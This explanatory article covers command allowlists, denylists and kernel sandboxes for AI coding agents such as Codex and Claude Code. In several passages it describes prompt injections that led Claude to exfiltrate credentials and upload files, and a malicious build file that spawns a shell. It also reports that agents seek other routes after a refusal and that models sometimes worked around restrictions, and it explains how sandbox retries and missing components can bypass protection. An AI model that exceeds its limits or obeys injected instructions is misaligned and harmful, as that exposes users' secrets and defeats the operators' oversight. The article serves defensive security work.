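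Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the number of lists as 1,709 in most places and 1,731 in one. The counts for the three agents add up to 1,709, so 1,731 is probably left over from an earlier draft. The repair figures are harder to reconcile. A list needs 217 more commands on average to block reading, but the comparison of versatile and single-purpose commands covers only 144 commands in total. Both figures can be right only if the first counts different ways of calling the same command separately, which the paper does not mention. The average list may therefore lack well under 217 different programs, though that would still be far more than the handful that list authors usually think of.

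The test assumes an attacker who knows the list and can choose the agent's commands, for example through prompt injection. An incomplete list is more useful against a model that merely makes mistakes, because it refuses the commands the model is most likely to produce. But the list can still fail, because an agent that cannot open a file with `cat` may try a different program to finish its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents look for another way to continue after a refusal.

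### Why refuse by default

Chen and Lin's definition helps to compare denylists with allowlists, which they did not test. Let *R* be the set of all commands, with their arguments, that produce some unwanted effect. A denylist is complete if it contains everything in *R*, and an allowlist is safe if it contains nothing in *R*.

Either way, no command in *R* can run, but whoever writes a denylist has to know every route to the effect on the whole machine, including the obscure ones. For an allowlist of ten programs, it is enough to know what those ten can do, alone and together. If somebody installs an eleventh program, the denylist may no longer be complete, while the allowlist still blocks the new program.

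Computer scientists call this principle fail-safe defaults. E. Glaser suggested in 1965 that systems should base access on permission instead of exclusion. The designers of any large system will fail to consider some objects properly, and the default determines whether those objects are accessible. If the system refuses access by default, the designers need a reason to make something accessible instead of having to think of every reason to forbid it.

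Marcus Ranum, who had written a firewall product in the 1990s, made the case more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). The first two ideas on his list are "Default Permit" and "Enumerating Badness", or trying to list everything harmful. An antivirus program of the time recognised about 75,000 viruses, and hundreds of new threats appeared every month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer, and thought it absurd to track 75,000 viruses when he could permit those 30 programs and refuse everything else.

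Executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for that, because nobody could know every program the company relied on. He replied that a chief technology officer who doesn't know what the company's technology is doing has a bigger problem than security. His answer is fair for an office where people use the same programs every day, but it is less convincing for a coding agent, because its users value it for working out which commands a new task needs.

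Ranum's count also has a more important limit here. He wanted to keep viruses and other foreign programs off a computer, and for that purpose each permitted program is one item to check. But a single shell or language interpreter among the 30 would defeat the whole list, as `man` defeated Ines's. The set of commands that a list permits must not overlap *R*, however few names are on the list.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allow every command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. It is unclear from the post whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Either way, many of the allowlists people have written for Claude Code hardly restrict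 it.

When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the broad rules in the user's allowlist so that the commands go to its reviewing model. To do so, it relies on a denylist of programs that can run arbitrary code. Anthropic acknowledges that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found a gap in Claude Code's list and reported it to the company.

Another of Ranum's examples avoids this difficulty. While working on a bank's website, he persuaded his client to list every correctly formed web address that the site used. Requests for any other address went to a separate, locked-down server. Because each entry was a complete request, outsiders had much less room to add anything. A sudo rule with exact arguments is closer to this than a list of program names. Listing complete requests suits a website, which gets the same requests every day, better than an agent that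 has a different task every hour.

A coding agent has to read source code, so any useful allowlist for it must include a program that reads files. If that program is `cat`, it will also print the passwords in the `.env` file. Removing every other file-reading program from the machine would not prevent this, because the agent needs `cat` to read the code. An allowlist could permit `cat` only with certain arguments, but OpenClaw's developers and rssh's maintainers found such checks difficult, and Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile".

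Refusing by default also works only if unlisted commands are actually refused. In the three-list scheme, a command that matches neither list goes to the evaluator. If the evaluator is a user who approves nearly everything, commands are in effect allowed by default, however short the allowlist. A reviewing model does not get tired, but it also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's first tests of auto mode, the reviewing model let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone further than its user intended.

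Chen and Lin recommend combining the lists with other methods, such as a reviewing model or a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation likewise refers developers to sandboxing for limits on file or network access that must hold however the agent words a command.

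## Kernel sandboxes for AI coding agents

A sandbox lets an agent choose its own commands but limits what the processes they start can reach. The kernel enforces most of these limits, and child processes inherit them, so they also apply to a pager or compressor started by another program. A coding agent usually runs under the developer's own account, but a sandbox can give its commands less access than the developer's other programs have. Linux has several mechanisms for this, and most agents combine them.

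### Namespaces and bubblewrap

The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* describes a namespace as a wrapper that gives the processes inside it what appears to be their own copy of a system-wide resource, such as the file tree, the process list or the network.

bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces and starts another program inside them. It begins with an empty file tree and adds only the directories its caller names, which the caller can make read-only. From then on, the kernel looks up every path in this new tree. If the caller left out Ines's home directory, a process that tries to open a file there gets the same error as if the file had never existed. The kernel doesn't need to compare the path with a list, because there is nothing at that path to open.

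bubblewrap can also hide all processes outside the sandbox and replace the network with a loopback device, through which the sandbox can only talk to itself. It sets the no-new-privileges flag, so SUID programs give no extra rights.

Bubblewrap's README warns that the tool is not a complete sandbox. Its protection depends entirely on how the caller configures it, and anything the caller adds to the sandbox's file tree might let a process escape. For example, if the tree includes the socket that programs use to send requests to systemd, a sandboxed process can have systemd run a command outside the sandbox.

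### Landlock

Landlock adds another permission check without changing the file tree. A process can use it to restrict itself without root privileges. The process specifies which kinds of action to restrict, such as reading, writing or executing files, and the kernel refuses those actions except where a rule allows them. Each rule covers a directory and everything below it. In an example from *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a process may read and execute files under `/usr` but may not write anywhere.

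When a process opens a file, the kernel checks these rules as well as the permission bits. Files that were already open when the rules took effect stay usable. Child processes inherit the rules, and a process can add stricter ones later but cannot remove any.

As of October 2026, Landlock cannot restrict some actions, including changing a file's permission bits or looking up its size and dates. A process that Landlock blocks from opening the developer's private key could therefore still find out that the key exists and change its permission bits. It could do neither in a bubblewrap sandbox that doesn't contain the key.

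The protection also varies with the age of the kernel. Salaün recommends that programs skip any restrictions an older kernel doesn't support, since partial protection is better than none. The same program may therefore have more access on an older kernel, and its user may not notice.

### Seccomp

Seccomp filters, which sudo uses for NOEXEC, check the number and arguments of each system call before the kernel carries it out. When a program opens a file, the filter receives the memory address of the file's name but cannot read the name stored there. It can therefore block all attempts to open files, but it cannot block only attempts to open `/etc/shadow`.

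This limitation is deliberate. If filters could read the name, a program might change it after the check but before the kernel used it. Sudo's intercept feature has this weakness. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for building sandboxes.

In an agent's sandbox, seccomp mostly closes gaps left by the other mechanisms. For instance, a separate network namespace does not block sockets that processes reach through the file tree, such as systemd's, but a seccomp filter can stop a process from creating sockets of that type. Filters also reduce the number of kernel functions that a hostile program can search for flaws.

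### Network proxies

Many tasks need some network access, and developers want to allow it by host name. Landlock's network rules cover only port numbers, so a rule that permits encrypted web traffic permits it to every web server. Agents therefore use a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the processes inside. The kernel blocks all other routes. A process sends the proxy a host name, and the proxy checks it against an allowlist before connecting.

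This allowlist applies no matter which program makes the request, unlike a list of commands. But programs that don't support proxies cannot connect at all, even to permitted hosts. According to Anthropic, these include plain `ssh` and most database drivers. The proxy normally cannot read encrypted traffic, so it relies on the host name the program gives it, and Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to exploit this to reach other hosts.

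On macOS, a built-in framework called Seatbelt can restrict access to both files and the network. A program starts under a profile, a set of rules about what it may access, and the rules also apply to its child processes.

### A shell that nobody approved

Tomasz is building an online shop in the folder `/home/tomasz/shop`. His agent's allowlist includes the project's build tool, which runs instructions from a file. A stranger has contributed a change to that file, and Tomasz has not read the change closely. One of the new instructions starts a shell.

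The allowlist does not help, because the agent ran only the build tool, which Tomasz had approved. But the agent runs its commands in a bubblewrap sandbox. The project folder is the only one of Tomasz's folders in the sandbox, and it is writable. The sandbox also contains the system's programs and libraries under `/usr`, read-only, because the commands need them. It has its own process and network namespaces and no proxy.

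| What the shell tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start Python or a compiler | It works, and the new program has the same limits as the shell. |
| Read Tomasz's SSH key in `/home/tomasz/.ssh` | The kernel finds no such file. |
| Replace a program in `/usr/bin` | The kernel refuses because the directory is read-only. |
| Become root through sudo | sudo starts without root's rights and fails. |
| Stop Tomasz's web browser | The shell cannot see the browser's process. |
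| Read passwords from the project's `.env` file | It works. |
| Send those passwords to a website | There is no network to send them over. |
| Delete the project's source code | It works. |

Unlike the restricted mode that Marek escaped, these limits apply to every program the shell starts, because the kernel enforces them.

The allowlist still permits as much as Marek's did, because the shell can run any program it finds, but those programs can now do less harm. The worst outcome is the loss or corruption of one folder, and Tomasz no longer has to know every feature of the build tool to work that out.

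### Codex and Claude Code

Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents offer such sandboxes, but with different defaults.

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these commands can write only to the current project and temporary directories, and they have no network access. Within the project, the `.git` folder, which holds the Git version-control history, and the folders for Codex's own settings are read-only. If Codex needs more access, it asks the user. A stricter mode allows only reading, and a third mode removes the limits.

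On Linux, Codex now relies on bubblewrap and seccomp. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier version that used Landlock to control file access. An entry from 8 October 2026 in Navigara's *Michael Bolin*, a log of code changes, describes the remaining Landlock code as "legacy" and notes limits in the file rules that code can enforce.

In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and does not run directly on Windows. Sandboxed commands can write to the project folder and a temporary directory, but they cannot change certain project files from which Claude Code, Git or the shell loads settings and code. The list of permitted hosts starts empty, and in an ordinary session Claude Code asks the user when a command tries to contact a host that isn't on it.

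By default, though, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, so in Tomasz's situation the shell could read his SSH key. Users can block access to particular files, or to all their personal files outside the working folders.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules instead, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. To confine all of these together, the user has to run Claude Code itself in a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

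A test at Anthropic shows why limits on reading files matter. In February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked routine, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network work in such a case, because the instruction came from the user. Claude Code's default sandbox would still have let a command read the credentials. The last obstacle would have been a request to approve the unfamiliar host, which in an ordinary session would have gone to the employee who had just pasted the prompt.

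### How many approvals a sandbox saves

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced its sandbox, reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The post does not report how many people used it, for how long, or for what kind of work. Anthropic's engineers may also have configured it better than a typical user would. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also presents sandboxing as a remedy for approval fatigue, but gives no figure.

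The 84% figure measures convenience, not safety. Fewer prompts could improve safety indirectly if people read the remaining ones more carefully, as Anthropic's approval experiment suggests they might.

How much sandboxing reduces permission prompts also depends on a setting. Claude Code can approve sandboxed commands automatically or keep asking about them as before. With the second option, the sandbox still protects the user but removes few of the prompts.

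### Tasks that need the network or a password

Developers constantly do things that a closed sandbox prevents, such as downloading libraries, testing against a database or publishing code. Each exception made to allow these tasks weakens the sandbox's protection.

Even a narrow exception can permit more than the user expects. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude upload the user's files to those servers under an attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic's new proxy also checks that each request carries the session's own credentials. The company now thinks of allowing a host as allowing everything a program can do there, much as allowing a program by name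 allows all of that program's features.

Some tools don't work in the sandbox, including Docker and, on macOS, Git over SSH. Claude Code lets users exclude such commands from the sandbox, but an excluded command runs with the user's full access, so safety again depends on the user knowing everything the program can do. Anthropic recommends giving the sandboxed command access to one more directory or host instead, if that is enough.

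Passwords and access keys are a particular problem because a program normally has to hold a secret in order to use it. There are several ways to avoid this:

- In the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, secrets are available only while the environment is being prepared. Codex removes them before the agent starts work.
- Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of the real secret. The proxy inserts the real one when a request goes to a permitted host. The command never learns the secret, but it can still use it for anything that host accepts.
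- The web version of Claude Code keeps Git credentials outside the sandbox. A separate service attaches them to a request only after checking details such as which branch of the project the agent is changing.

The last design is the narrowest and comes closest to Hardy's object capabilities, because it gives the agent the right to do one thing to one project. But someone had to write a service that understands Git, and a developer who uses ten other services would need a similar one for each.

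### Settings that switch the sandbox off

A user can turn off either sandbox, and some settings have the same effect less obviously. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. An organisation that depends on the sandbox can configure Claude Code not to start in that case.

Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In an ordinary session, the user has to approve the retry, and a label on the prompt shows that the command will run unsandboxed. A tired user may approve it anyway, because the retry looks like the obvious fix. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can lead to a command running outside the sandbox this way. A strict mode disables the retries.

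A sandbox may also fail inside a container, because the container may block the kernel features that bubblewrap needs. In this case, OpenAI advises configuring the container as the security boundary and turning off Codex's own sandbox. This is reasonable if the container is properly isolated, but even then a malicious project could steal anything inside it, including the credentials Codex uses.

### One kernel for everyone

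Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp are all parts of the kernel, and sandboxed processes share that kernel with everything else on the machine. A kernel flaw like the one Qualys reported may therefore let a process escape its sandbox, however strict the sandbox's rules are.

The sandboxing features can add flaws of their own. Linux has user namespaces so that ordinary users can create the other kinds of namespace. A process in a user namespace has root's powers over that namespace but not over the rest of the machine. Bubblewrap's README cites a 2016 vulnerability in which this feature let local users become root.

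Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces by default since version 24.04, which stops bubblewrap from working. Anthropic's instructions add an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's suggested command lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, which is simpler but exposes more of the kernel.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so even a process that becomes root inside it still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. Claude Cowork executes code this way. Anthropic chose the stronger boundary because office workers cannot be expected to judge shell commands. However, a virtual machine is slower to start, and companies' security software, which checks employees' computers for suspicious activity, cannot monitor what happens inside it.

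### Harm inside the permitted folder

A sandbox cannot protect the files in a folder from a process that has to edit them. An agent that misunderstands its task, or follows a stranger's instruction, can delete source code or quietly add a security flaw that may do no harm until Tomasz publishes the shop.

Version control helps users recover files that an agent deletes. OpenAI advises users to save their work in Git often and review the agent's changes. Codex makes `.git` read-only, so a command in the sandbox cannot destroy the saved versions. Claude Code lets commands write to most of `.git` so that the agent can save its own work, which gives users more reason to keep a second copy elsewhere. In Claude Cowork, users can let the agent edit a folder but not delete anything from it.

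A deliberately added flaw is harder to deal with, because a person has to notice it. In *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, Miner (2026) discusses Pillar Security's July 2026 finding that programs outside a sandbox may trust files that an agent wrote inside it.

An agent can cause problems even without an attacker. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. The company had written in May that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal. A boundary that is adequate for one model may therefore need another review when the developer switches to a new one.

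### What a list adds to a sandbox

Anthropic says the sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Command lists are still useful alongside it because they can distinguish cases that the kernel cannot.

The simplest use of command rules is to prevent accidents. Inside the project folder, the kernel treats deleting one temporary file and deleting all the source code as the same kind of action, but a rule can catch the usual command for deleting a whole directory, which prevents many accidents. Similarly, if Tomasz has permitted the host that stores his code, the proxy lets the agent both download code and publish it. Requiring approval for `git push` ordinarily lets the agent download code freely but not publish it without his consent. Claude Code applies such rules even when it approves other sandboxed commands automatically.

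Lists also make the record of a session easier to understand. Landlock can log the actions it refuses, but each entry covers a single action by a process. Codex can log each action the agent proposes, whether it was approved, and whether a setting or the user made the decision, though this logging is off by default. With it on, someone investigating a problem can see what the agent was trying to do.

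Finally, the program around the model can ask a person before a command starts, whereas the kernel in the sandboxes described here only returns an error, and the agent may then try something else. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox sets the boundary and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask to cross it. An optional reviewing model considers only actions that need approval, so routine work inside the sandbox continues without review. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires the sandbox, permits the hosts it expects Codex to need and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

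The two controls can also interfere with each other. In Claude Code, an allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. Suppose Tomasz had added an allow rule for his build tool so that Claude Code would stop asking about it every few minutes. If a build failed because it needed the network, Claude Code could run it again with his full access, without a prompt. The stranger's shell could then read his SSH key and send it over the network. Tomasz can prevent this by turning on the strict mode, or by adding a rule that makes Claude Code ask before every such retry.
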